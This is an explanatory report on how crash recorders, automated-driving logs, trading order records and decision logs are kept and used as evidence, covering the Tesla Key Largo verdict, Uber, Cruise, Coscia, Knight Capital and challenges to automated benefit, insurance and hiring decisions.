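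UNECE's *UN Regulation No 160* (2021) sets the technical format for cars. It too requires five seconds of data at two samples a second, but it has room for three events and covers more systems than Part 563, including whether automatic emergency braking was warning the driver, braking, faulty or off. An investigator can therefore tell that the system did not brake, but not why it failed to detect an obstacle. The UN format also adds a trigger for pedestrian crashes, the firing of a device such as a pop-up bonnet, but this helps only if the car has one. A proposed amendment listed by GlobalAutoRegs would add emergency braking as a trigger.

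The UN format leaves out the date, time, location, driver and vehicle identification number. EU law goes further and forbids the recorder from storing anything that could identify the car or its owner. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/545* (2022) also requires manufacturers to protect the data against manipulation and bars them from making it available over a wireless connection. Part 563 has no comparable security rule, and in 2026 NHTSA declined a request to add one because it was outside the scope of the amendment.

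The dispute is about Article 6(4)(d) of the 2019 regulation, which lets national authorities receive the data "only for the purpose of accident research and analysis". Ritsema van Eck and Vellinga (2022), in *The New Car Safety Rules of the GSR*, note that the data could be useful to prosecutors and parties to civil cases. But they read the provision as limiting access to national road safety authorities, which would exclude insurers. Jones Day's *Black Boxes in Automobiles* (2021) went further and said that only the manufacturer could access the data, which is hard to reconcile with a provision that lets authorities receive them.

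There is a reasonable case for allowing courts to use the data. Reconstructing one crash for a judge is a form of accident analysis, and EUDARTS considers individual investigations possible where the law permits them. UNECE's text leaves retrieval to national or regional law. A strict ban would also prevent a driver wrongly accused of speeding from using the car's own record as a defence. However, the word "only" must exclude some uses, and the Commission's regulation describes the recorder's purpose as helping countries to study road safety and assess safety measures. Prosecutors have a better argument than insurers for using the data because they are at least national authorities.

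Anonymity protects drivers in a research database of thousands of crashes. It offers little protection in an individual case, because police who remove a recorder from a wrecked car already know whose car it is.

The EU Court of Justice has not settled the question. Even if it adopts the strict reading, national courts may not have to exclude data that someone has already retrieved. In 2018 Germany's Federal Court of Justice allowed dashcam footage as evidence in a civil case about a collision, although the continuous filming had broken data protection law. The judges weighed the other driver's privacy against the claimant's interest in proving what happened, and a court could apply the same test to EDR data.

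## Have logs of automated driving led to liability or penalties?

In the US, logs of automated driving have helped plaintiffs win a $243 million verdict against Tesla, which is appealing. After a fatal Uber test drive, the log showed that the software was faulty, but only the test driver was convicted. Cruise paid fines because it gave authorities an incomplete account of a crash that its car had recorded.

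Who is legally driving depends on the kind of system. Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 driver-assistance system. It can steer, accelerate and brake, but the human must watch the road and remains the driver. At Level 3, the software drives and the human may look away, but must take over when the car signals. A Level 4 car needs no human driver, at least in certain areas or conditions.

### The Key Largo crash

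On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S toward a T-intersection in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car passed a stop sign at about 62 mph, hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe and pushed it into two people. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Angulo and the Benavides family settled with McGee and sued Tesla in federal court.

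According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), the parties agreed that Autopilot would not go faster than 45 mph on that road by itself, but that McGee was pressing the accelerator. They also agreed that the owner's manual said the steering function was only for highways and limited-access roads, yet the software let drivers use it on rural roads like that one.

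No neutral federal investigator had analysed the data, so the plaintiffs depended on Tesla and on their own experts. Tesla told the court that the NTSB did not investigate this crash, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Parties’ Motions in Limine*.

### How the snapshot went missing

Right after the crash, the car uploaded its camera video and other data in one file, which Tesla calls a collision snapshot. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that Tesla's servers automatically confirmed receipt. The car then marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas normally do. A file marked for deletion usually stays in memory until new data overwrite it. Server logs put the upload at 18:16 Pacific time, about two minutes after the crash, according to Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected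 police and plaintiffs to avoid blame*, which draws on the trial transcripts.

The police had the first chance to obtain the snapshot. Corporal David Riso of the Florida Highway Patrol testified that a Tesla lawyer told him he did not need a subpoena and told him what to write in a letter instead. Electrek reports that Tesla's response included call logs and the owner's manual but not the snapshot. In June 2019 Riso took two of the car's computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician told him the data were corrupted. The technician later swore that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer, which held the snapshot, but Tesla withdrew that account after finding evidence against it. Switching the computer on was risky because it could start a software update and overwrite the deleted file.

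Starting in May 2023, the plaintiffs asked Tesla for the crash data and an "augmented" video, which Tesla can make from a snapshot to show what the car detected and planned. Tesla supplied front-camera footage and some diagnostic data but said it had no snapshot. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) gives the company's explanation. Tesla's servers normally unpack each snapshot and index it under one number for the Autopilot computer and another for the trip. Tesla said it had searched for both numbers, found neither, and concluded that the car had never sent the snapshot.

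In August 2024 the plaintiffs got the two computers from the Highway Patrol. That October, a hacker known as greentheonly, working for their lawyers, searched a forensic copy of the Autopilot computer's memory. Within minutes he found the deleted data and confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot. The memory also held the file's name, hash and location on Tesla's servers, according to Electrek. Tesla then admitted that it had the snapshot all along.

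The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding the snapshot and trying to destroy it. They asked Judge Beth Bloom to enter judgment against the company, or at least to treat the car as defective. She refused in April 2025 because she did not find enough evidence that Tesla had deliberately withheld the data or tried to destroy it, and the plaintiffs now had the data with three months left before trial. But she called Tesla's failure to produce the data negligent and ordered the company to pay the plaintiffs' costs of obtaining and analysing the snapshot, including lawyers' and experts' fees.

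Some press accounts go further than this ruling. Electrek's headline says that Tesla lied. Thadani and Siddiqui cite testimony from a manager on the Autopilot team that someone at Tesla had probably acted to delete the server copy, although Electrek reports that Tesla eventually produced that copy intact. A later Electrek article, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, says that the trial judge sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" violations. That order, which CleanTechnica (2025) quotes, came from a separate Florida case and concerned Tesla's failure to hand over other documents under two orders from 2023.

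### Two readings of the same data

The plaintiffs used the snapshot to make their own augmented video. In it the car detects a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away, and plans a path straight through the Tahoe. The plaintiffs also said that radar data showed the car detecting the Tahoe from more than 350 feet. At a constant 62 mph, those distances leave very little time:

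| Event | Distance to impact | Time to impact |
|---|---|---|
| An attentive driver could see the intersection | At least 1,000 feet | 11 seconds |
| Radar detects the Tahoe, according to the plaintiffs | More than 350 feet | 3.8 seconds |
| Video shows a vehicle detected | About 170 feet | 1.9 seconds |
| Autopilot switches itself off | About 150 feet | 1.65 seconds |
| Video shows a pedestrian detected | About 116 feet | 1.3 seconds |

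Tesla's lawyer told the jury that the snapshot was "amazingly helpful" because it proved that McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching the road. McGee had told the emergency operator that he had been looking down, and he later testified that nothing had prevented him from avoiding the crash.

The plaintiffs used the same data to argue that the car had detected the danger and done nothing. It had registered the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but sounded no alarm and never applied its emergency brakes. Both sides could be right, since the driver and the car may each have failed to react.

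The claim that the car should have warned McGee depends heavily on the detection distance. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react at that speed covers about 136 feet before braking, and a hard stop takes roughly another 160 feet. A warning at 170 feet would have come too late, but one at 350 feet could have prevented the crash. Automatic braking has almost no reaction time, so even at 170 feet it could have made the impact much weaker.

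However, the data did not establish that the emergency brakes should have worked. The parties disagreed about whether McGee had disabled them by pressing the accelerator, and the plaintiffs' engineer, Alan Moore, never firmly concluded that the brakes should have triggered. The log also did not show why Autopilot switched itself off 1.65 seconds before impact.

Older log entries may have hurt Tesla's case as much as the snapshot did. In the three months that McGee owned the car, it recorded 23 "strikeouts", each of which interrupted his use of Autopilot because he was not paying attention. He often got around them by pulling over and shifting into park, then back into drive. On the final trip, he had already had one strikeout and five audible warnings. These entries supported the argument that Tesla's driver monitoring was too weak and that the company had evidence of this in its own records.

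The two sides disagreed about how many warnings McGee received before the crash. The pretrial order describes an alert 66 seconds before the crash and then none until Autopilot switched off. In its motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) counts one audible and four visual warnings in the last 75 seconds.

### The verdict and the effect of the missing data

In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It awarded $59 million to Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million to Angulo, according to Hanson Bridgett (2025). Tesla's share of these awards was about $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* notes that most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been the Teslas' own drivers. In most states, a driver 67% at fault would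 have received nothing.

*Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) describes three features that the plaintiffs argued the car should have had: a block on using Autopilot in the area of the crash, a camera to monitor the driver, and automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane. The snapshot mattered most for the third. The first needed little log evidence, because everyone knew which road McGee was on and that Autopilot had worked there. But according to Electrek, Moore testified that the car's own map data marked the area as a restricted zone for automatic steering.

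No log could show what McGee would have done without Autopilot. The plaintiffs' safety expert, Mary Cummings, conceded that it would be speculative to say he would not have been holding the phone. The jury had to decide that question from testimony about how drivers behave.

The jury also heard a great deal about the missing data. According to Tesla's motion, three witnesses testified about nothing else. After the evidence closed, Bloom ruled that Tesla's handling of the data could not justify punitive damages, because it happened after the crash and had not caused the injuries. But she let the plaintiffs argue in closing that Tesla's handling of the data showed "consciousness of guilt" about the alleged defects, and she refused Tesla's request for a correcting instruction or a mistrial. Tesla argues that this tainted the whole verdict.

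Nobody can measure how much the data dispute affected the verdict, because juries do not give reasons. Tesla, which wants a new trial, has an interest in blaming the dispute. Cummings had no such interest, but told the press she thought the jury had awarded punitive damages because Tesla covered up data. Two experts in Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025) instead emphasised Tesla's failure to keep Autopilot off unsuitable roads and its inadequate driver monitoring.

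If the dispute swayed the jury, it probably affected the $200 million in punitive damages more than the finding that Tesla was 33% at fault. The agreed facts about the road, the strikeouts and the lack of an alarm were enough to support some fault by Tesla. Punitive damages required clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence, and a jury that believed Tesla had hidden evidence would have more readily accepted that it had acted that way.

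Bloom upheld the verdict in a decision made public on 20 February 2026. Insurance Journal (2026) quotes her as saying that the trial evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's brief supporting Tesla lists as issues whether the company is liable at all under Florida law and whether the punitive damages are excessive, but does not list the data evidence. Florida, Alabama and Georgia also filed a brief for Tesla, asking the court at least to limit punitive damages to three times Tesla's own share of the compensation, or about $128 million. The Chamber's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) page still listed the appeal as pending in August 2026.

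### The Texas house crash

In a 2026 case, a Tesla Model 3 crashed into a family's home in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that the NTSB found the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down.

McGee had also pressed the accelerator, but by no more than 20%, and both sides agreed that this left Autopilot at least partly engaged. The percentage was essential because a log entry that recorded only "accelerator pressed" could not have distinguished the two cases.

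The finding helps Tesla but would not necessarily defeat a lawsuit. It does not explain why the driver pressed the pedal, and a plaintiff could argue that the car should have refused to accelerate toward a house. As in air crash cases, the parties would have to rely on their own experts rather than the NTSB's conclusions.

### Uber in Tempe

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with Uber's experimental self-driving system, and an employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. Unlike the Tesla log, the record in this case let investigators follow the software's changing interpretation of what was ahead. The NTSB published the sequence in its 2019 report:

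| Time before impact | What the software did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | Detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 seconds | Reclassified her as "other" |
| 4.2 to 2.7 seconds | Switched repeatedly between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 seconds | Classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 seconds | Returned to "other" and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 seconds | Classified her as a bicycle in the car's path, and began a one-second wait |
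| 0.2 seconds | Sounded an alert and began to slow the car |

The reclassifications were dangerous because the software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it changed the label, so it kept treating Herzberg as a new object and failed to detect that she was crossing the road. Uber had not designed the system to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks. Uber also chose the one-second wait, which was meant to stop the car from braking hard at false alarms but used up most of the time left.

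This is about as clear an account of a software failure as a log can give, but the criminal case was not based on it. In March 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

The important evidence against her came from other records. A camera inside the car showed her repeatedly looking down, and records from the streaming service Hulu showed a television programme playing on her account until about the time of the crash. Her lawyers said she had only been listening to it. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause, and Uber's poor safety procedures and poor supervision of its test drivers as contributing factors.

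The log showed that Uber's engineers had made bad design choices. To convict someone over those choices, a prosecutor would generally have had to prove that a particular person knew or should have known of the risk and ignored it. A prosecutor might find that proof in engineers' messages, but not in a record of object labels. No civil jury examined the log either, because Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks.

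### Cruise in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. Cruise's data showed that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact and so treated pulling over as the safe response.

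Cruise had video of the dragging by the next morning, but did not mention the dragging in its first reports to regulators. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said that Cruise had shown it a video that ended when the car first stopped. A law firm that Cruise hired concluded that staff had tried to play the whole video, but that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing it properly. The staff did not tell the officials about the dragging, choosing instead to rely on the video to show it.

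Four authorities took action:

| Authority | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| California DMV, October 2023 | Suspended Cruise's driverless permits | Risk to the public, and misrepresentation of safety information |
| California Public Utilities Commission, June 2024 | $112,500 | Cruise had withheld information about the crash |
| NHTSA, September 2024 | $1.5 million | Crash reports omitted the dragging |
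| US Justice Department, November 2024 | $500,000 | Cruise admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation |

Cruise made all three payments, about $2.1 million in total, because of what it told the authorities or left out. The suspension harmed the company more than the payments did, and was based partly on the driving itself. Cruise also recalled the software in 950 cars and paid the injured woman a settlement of $8 million or more, according to press reports.

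Proving that a report was incomplete is much easier than proving that a driving decision was unlawful. The authorities only had to compare what Cruise had told them with the company's own recording. To penalise the decision to pull over, they would have needed a rule about how a driverless car should behave with someone trapped underneath it, and no such rule existed.

### Recording who was driving

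With Level 3 systems, a court may first have to decide whether the person or the software was driving. UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, requires a recorder for this purpose, called a data storage system for automated driving. The regulation covers automated lane keeping, which drives a car on motorways and similar roads at up to 130 km/h (60 km/h before 2023).

Unlike an ordinary crash recorder, this one keeps a list of events over months of driving, including each time the system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, begins an emergency manoeuvre or detects a collision. Each entry has a date, a time, a reason where one applies, and the software version. In an invented crash, the list might look like this:

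| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:02:10 | System switched on |
| 14:31:05 | System asks the driver to take over, unplanned event |
| 14:31:11 | Driver takes over by steering |
| 14:31:13 | Collision detected |

The list shows that the human was driving at the moment of the collision and had been for about two seconds. Each time need only be accurate to within a second, so the real interval could be anywhere from almost zero to four seconds. However, the entries must preserve the order of events.

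That may not be enough to make the driver liable. Under Regulation 157, the system normally has to keep driving for at least ten seconds after such a request before it begins to stop the car, so this driver took over in time. Whether the system should have issued the request sooner depends on what its sensors detected, and this recorder does not have to store that.

The US regulator NHTSA requires companies to report certain serious crashes if the driving system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. If only the system's state at impact counted, a system could shift responsibility for every unavoidable crash to the driver by switching off just beforehand. In 2022 NHTSA reported on a group of Tesla crashes in which Autopilot had switched off, on average, less than a second before impact.

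Regulation 157 also requires protection against tampering, a standard way of reading the data, and memory that survives a serious crash. It leaves national law to decide who can access the data. Section 63a of Germany's Road Traffic Act, which dates from 2017, is an unusually detailed example. The car must store its position and the time whenever control passes between the driver and the system, the system asks the driver to take over, or a technical fault occurs. Traffic authorities can request the data. After an accident, the car's registered keeper must have the data sent to anyone who needs them to bring or defend a claim.

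This gives an injured person in Germany more direct access to information than the Benavides family had, but to far less of it. It would not have helped the family, because the section does not cover driver assistance such as Autopilot. The data also show only whether the driver or the system was in control, which nobody disputed in Key Largo.

Section 63a also limits how long the data may be kept, normally to six months, or to three years if the car was in an accident. Germany's three-year limitation period for lawsuits starts only at the end of the year, so the data can be deleted while the victim can still sue. After a crash on 10 January 2027, the data would be due for deletion in January 2030, but the victim could normally sue until the end of 2030.

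Driverless vehicles need a fuller record because there is no handover between driver and system to look for. A 2021 amendment to the German act requires their keepers to store data such as speed, acceleration, software version and outside commands when there is an accident or near-accident. In January 2026, a UN working party approved a draft regulation on automated driving systems, with a vote planned for that June. The regulation would extend the recording requirement beyond lane keeping.

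## How do financial regulators use the records of trading algorithms?

Financial regulators use order records to reconstruct what trading algorithms did and to find patterns that suggest manipulation. These records have helped secure a criminal conviction and large penalties, but prosecutors have usually needed other evidence of the trader's intent.

An order record is a machine decision log of a trading algorithm's output. It gives the time, price and size of each order, and shows whether the algorithm changed or cancelled it and whether anyone traded against it. It doesn't contain the calculation behind the order. It usually also leaves out the market prices the algorithm was responding to, but investigators can get this main input from exchanges, which keep those prices.

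### What EU firms and exchanges record

The EU's rules on algorithmic trading come from a 2014 law, MiFID II, and a set of detailed technical standards (RTS), of which RTS 6 covers firms that trade by algorithm. Its last chapter, the European Commission's *High-Frequency Algorithmic Trading Technique and Final Provisions*, applies to high-frequency firms, whose algorithms send large numbers of orders at very high speed. These firms must record each order in a set format immediately after sending it and keep the record for five years, ten times the EU AI Act's minimum. RTS 6 also requires every firm that trades by algorithm to record each material change to its software, including who made it and who approved it.

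Exchanges and other trading venues must also keep records of orders under RTS 24, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/580* (2017). The required fields include a code for the person or algorithm that made the trading decision. Venues must number events in ascending order, which makes a missing entry easier to notice. Because the firm and the venue each keep a record of the same order, an investigator can compare the two.

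EU authorities don't automatically receive all of these records. Firms report completed trades by the end of the next working day, but they and the trading venues only have to supply order records on request, according to the European Commission's (2016) memorandum on RTS 24. An authority therefore needs some reason to ask, such as an odd price movement or a report from an exchange. A European Commission (2025) regulation extends order record-keeping to crypto trading platforms, in a machine-readable format that lets authorities compare the records.

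### Why the clocks matter

An investigator following a trader across two exchanges has to know which event came first. The original clock standard, RTS 25, required firms to synchronise their clocks to Coordinated Universal Time. A venue may receive several thousand orders a second, so timestamps to the nearest second would be too coarse to detect some kinds of manipulation, according to the recitals of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/574* (2017). A new regulation replaced RTS 25 in March 2026. The table shows its limits on clock error, from the European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025), and the limits for brokers in a pending US proposal, as described in Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). The last column is calculated from these limits, since one clock may run fast and the other slow.

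| Clock | Maximum error | Gap within which two such clocks may show events in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| EU high-frequency traders and the fastest venues | 100 microseconds | 200 microseconds |
| EU venues that take over a millisecond to process an order | 1 millisecond | 2 milliseconds |
| EU voice trading and negotiated deals | 1 second | 2 seconds |
| US brokers, most orders | 50 milliseconds | 100 milliseconds |
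| US brokers, manual orders only | 1 second | 2 seconds |

The new EU regulation requires the fastest traders to record times to 0.1 microseconds, instead of the one microsecond required by RTS 25, but still allows their clocks to be off by up to 100 microseconds. The extra digit can help an investigator put events from one clock in order, but it doesn't make comparisons of times between two firms more reliable.

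A timestamp also depends on where in the system the firm applies it, because an order may leave the trading program some time before it leaves the building. Under Article 16 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025), firms must be able to identify exactly where they apply the timestamp and show that this point stays the same. They must review their compliance every year.

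### The US Consolidated Audit Trail

The United States collects order records in one database, the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). It grew out of the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. Regulators took almost five months to publish a full account because they had to assemble data from many sources. In 2012 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, adopted Rule 613, requiring the exchanges and the industry's self-regulator, FINRA, to build the system. Brokers began reporting to it in 2020.

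The database tracks each order for shares or options from its creation through routing, change, cancellation or execution, as a notice from the SEC (2026) describes. If a broker sends half of a customer's order to an exchange and the other half to a second broker, both brokers and the exchange report their part, and the database uses shared identifiers to join the reports into one history. A regulator can then search for a trader who places misleading orders through one broker and profits through another, even if neither broker sees anything unusual.

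The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) has cost far more than planned. PolicyRisk's *SEC Probes Audit Trails* (2026) cites a 2016 estimate of $55.8 million a year, compared with budgets of over $248 million for 2025 and about $156 million for 2026. In July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the SEC's method of sharing the cost, mainly because the agency had not justified letting exchanges pass their share on to brokers. FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model* describes the temporary replacement, which splits the CAT charge for each trade equally among the exchange, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker.

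Critics also object to a government database of people's investments. The head of the American Securities Association, a trade group, called it "a honeypot of sensitive investor information" and warned of warrantless surveillance and foreign hackers (Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*). Earlier in 2026 the SEC permanently stopped collecting personally identifiable information. This makes a data breach less harmful, and regulators who find a suspicious account can still ask the broker for the owner's name. But the change doesn't go far enough for people who object to the government tracking every trade without a warrant.

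On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to repeal Rule 613 and run the database itself, with money from Congress. Exchanges and brokers would report much the same data as they do now, but directly to the SEC or a company it appoints. Comments are due by 25 January 2027. SEC chairman Paul Atkins (2026) wrote in *SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should be Made to CAT* that the transition would probably last until late 2027. Rule 613 remains in force until the SEC adopts a final rule. The plan would end the dispute over fees, but the database would depend on Congress's annual spending decisions.

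### How a pattern became proof in *Coscia*

The best-known conviction based on algorithmic orders is that of Michael Coscia, a futures trader who used two programs in 2011 to trade in the United States and London. The case did not involve the CAT, which doesn't cover futures. In 2015 a jury convicted Coscia of fraud and of spoofing, which US law defines as bidding or offering "with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". The federal appeals court in Chicago upheld the conviction in *United States v. Coscia* (Seventh Circuit, 2017).

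Here is an invented example of the kind of trading at issue. Buyers are offering 99.98 for a futures contract and sellers want 100.03.

| Time | Event in the order record |
|---|---|
| 0 ms | Trader offers to sell 5 contracts at 100.03 |
| 40 ms | Same trader bids for 60 contracts at 99.99 |
| 80 ms | Same trader bids for 60 more at 100.00 |
| 120 ms | Same trader bids for 60 more at 100.01 |
| 200 ms | Someone else buys the 5 contracts at 100.03 |
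| 203 ms | Trader cancels all three bids |

The large bids make it look as if demand is rising, so another trader pays 100.03. The program can then do the reverse, placing large offers to sell so that it can buy five contracts back at 99.98. In Coscia's trading, a full cycle took about two-thirds of a second. He repeated it tens of thousands of times and made about $1.4 million.

One such cycle proves very little, because traders often change their minds and algorithms cancel most of their orders as prices move. An investigator therefore has to link all the trader's orders and compare what happened to the small and large ones. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, other traders filled 35.61% of Coscia's small orders but only 0.08% of his large ones.

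Regulators then compare the trader with others in the same market. On the London exchange, Coscia's average order was about 16 times the size of his average trade, while the ratio for other traders was between 0.91 and 2.64. His trading was unusual, but an unusual strategy can be lawful. Coscia argued that his large orders were real, since anyone could have traded with them before he cancelled them, and a few people did.

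The programmer, Jeremiah Park, supplied much of the evidence of intent. He testified that Coscia had asked for software whose large orders would act as a decoy and push the market. The software cancelled the large orders if a set time passed (usually measured in milliseconds), if the small order was completely filled, or if a large order was partly filled. The last condition is especially hard to explain innocently, because a trader who wants 60 contracts and gets three would normally want the other 57.

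The court accepted that honest traders also program orders to cancel automatically. They intend to trade unless some condition arises, whereas a spoofer never wants the order filled. Both can leave the same cancellation entry. Park's account supplied most of the missing evidence of intent. The prosecution could answer the suspicion that he was shifting blame to his client, because the order records showed trading that matched the design he described.

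Coscia later sought a new trial, arguing in part that the trading data shown to the jury contained errors, but the appeals court refused in 2021. Order records, like other logs, can contain errors, and the defendant usually has to find them.

In the 2019 prosecution of programmer Jitesh Thakkar, much depended on evidence from outside the trading records. Thakkar's company had built software for Navinder Sarao, a British trader who pleaded guilty to spoofing and testified at the trial. The records showed how Sarao had traded, but the central question was what Thakkar knew when he built the software. The judge acquitted him on one count, the jury could not agree on the other two, and prosecutors dropped the case.

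### Knight Capital's missing controls

Regulators do not need evidence of intent when the offence is a lack of safeguards. On the morning of 1 August 2012, the US broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a software error. In a 2013 order, the SEC found that Knight had broken the agency's market access rule, which requires brokers to have controls that stop erroneous orders and orders that exceed set financial limits.

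Knight had installed new code on its order-routing servers, but a technician missed one of the eight. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the signal that had once switched Power Peg on. When customers' orders arrived with that signal, the eighth server kept sending out smaller orders even after the customers' orders had been filled.

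Regulators could measure the damage precisely from the order records. In about 45 minutes, Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into millions of its own and made over four million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion in unwanted purchases and about $3.15 billion in unwanted short sales.

The breach lay in Knight's procedures rather than in any of those figures. The SEC found that nobody had to check the technician's work, and that no control compared the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it. Before the market opened, Knight's systems also sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned Power Peg and an error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. The firm paid a $12 million penalty, which was much smaller than its trading loss.

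The EU's rule on recording software changes addresses part of this problem. Under it, a Knight employee would have had to record the change and its approval, but that entry could have looked normal even though one server still ran the old code.

### Jane Street in India

In July 2025 India's securities regulator, SEBI, used trading data to accuse Jane Street, a large US trading firm, of manipulating an index of bank shares. SEBI's interim order barred the firm from the market and impounded ₹48.4 billion (about $565 million) of alleged unlawful gains.

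SEBI's main example was 17 January 2024. It said that Jane Street companies bought about ₹43.7 billion of bank shares and futures that morning, which pushed the index up, while building a far larger position in options that would profit if the index fell. They sold the shares and futures later that day, losing about ₹0.6 billion on them, and made about ₹7.3 billion on the options. To see this, SEBI had to combine the trades of four companies in the group across three kinds of product, because the share trades alone would have looked like an ordinary loss.

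SEBI had no equivalent of Park, so it inferred the purpose largely from the economics. The losing trades made sense to it only as a way of moving the index. It also noted that the firm continued similar trading after an exchange warned it in February 2025. Jane Street appealed and said it was doing ordinary arbitrage, which means profiting from a price difference between related products. Arbitrage can also involve buying shares while betting against them through options, so the direction of the trades does not settle the dispute. SEBI's better evidence is the size of the options position, about seven times that of the shares and futures, and the way the firm's orders moved prices. The order was provisional, and SEBI let the firm resume trading after it deposited the money.

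### Why this is harder in other fields

Finance comes closest to using machine logs for routine enforcement, partly because the exchange keeps its own record of every order it receives. A trader can delete an order from its own log but not from the exchange's. When software refuses a loan, there is no second record of what the software did.

Regulators also penalise firms for bad records without having to prove that the records hid anything. In January 2025 two Robinhood brokerage companies agreed to pay a combined $45 million to settle with the SEC over a range of violations, including giving the agency incomplete or inaccurate data on hundreds of millions of trades for more than five years. US brokers must also store many of their records in a form that protects against undetected changes.

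The law on spoofing also helps because it concerns orders and cancellations, which the records contain. Investigators can search for suspicious sequences and then look for evidence of intent. A bank's log, by contrast, often lacks the personal traits needed to detect discrimination. Banks also use different fields and scoring scales, so an authority can't simply run the same query on all their logs. The EU AI Act doesn't require common identifiers or synchronised clocks.

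## Have logs helped people challenge automated decisions about benefits, insurance, work and credit?

Logs have helped a few people challenge automated decisions, mainly by showing how a company made those decisions. The largest payouts have come from governments whose rules or procedures were unlawful regardless of what the logs contained. Three large US lawsuits over insurance and hiring software have not reached trial. The table shows where the main cases stood in early December 2026.

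| Case | Decision at issue | Part the records played | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cigna, US | Refusals to pay for medical tests | Internal records prompted the lawsuit | Survived a motion in part; pending |
| Foodinho, Italy | Delivery riders' access to shifts | Inspectors examined the company's systems | Findings and fines, 2021 and 2024 |
| Svea Ekonomi, Finland | Refusal of credit | The scoring showed the use of sex and language | Finding of discrimination, 2018 |
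| Uber and Ola, Netherlands | Dismissals, deductions and allocation of work | Drivers sued to get them | Findings largely for the drivers, 2023 |
| UnitedHealth, US | Ending cover for nursing care | Patients are obtaining some through discovery | Survived a motion in part; pending |
| Workday, US | Rejections of job applicants | Court refused the most useful ones | Survived motions in part; pending |
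| iTutorGroup, US | Rejections of job applicants | An applicant's own test exposed the rule | Settlement, 2023 |
| Michigan, US | Accusations of benefit fraud | Minor | Survived a motion, then settled, 2022 |
| Robodebt, Australia | Demands to repay benefits | Minor | Agreed court declaration, 2019, then settlements |
| Houston, US | Teachers' performance scores | Teachers could not check the scores | Survived a motion, then settled, 2017 |

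### Records that exposed the process

The US health insurer Cigna screens claims for certain tests and treatments with a process called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. The software checks whether Cigna accepts the test or treatment for the patient's diagnosis. If not, a Cigna doctor signs the refusal, according to ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation whose reporters saw internal company records. The records included a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx claims each doctor had handled. Over two months in 2022, the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors reject claims without examining them.

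Few patients would have known to ask for these records, which Cigna kept to track its doctors' output. After the story appeared in March 2023, patients sued the company in California. They said their insurance plans promised that a medical director, one of Cigna's doctors, would decide whether a treatment was medically necessary. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California let this claim proceed in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The judge held that Cigna could not read the promise as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

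Some of the patients' claims survived the motion to dismiss, but at this stage the judge had to assume that their account of PxDx was true. He dismissed their claims for unpaid benefits because they had not identified the plan terms that covered their treatments. The remaining dispute is therefore mainly about who made the decisions, rather than whether they were right.

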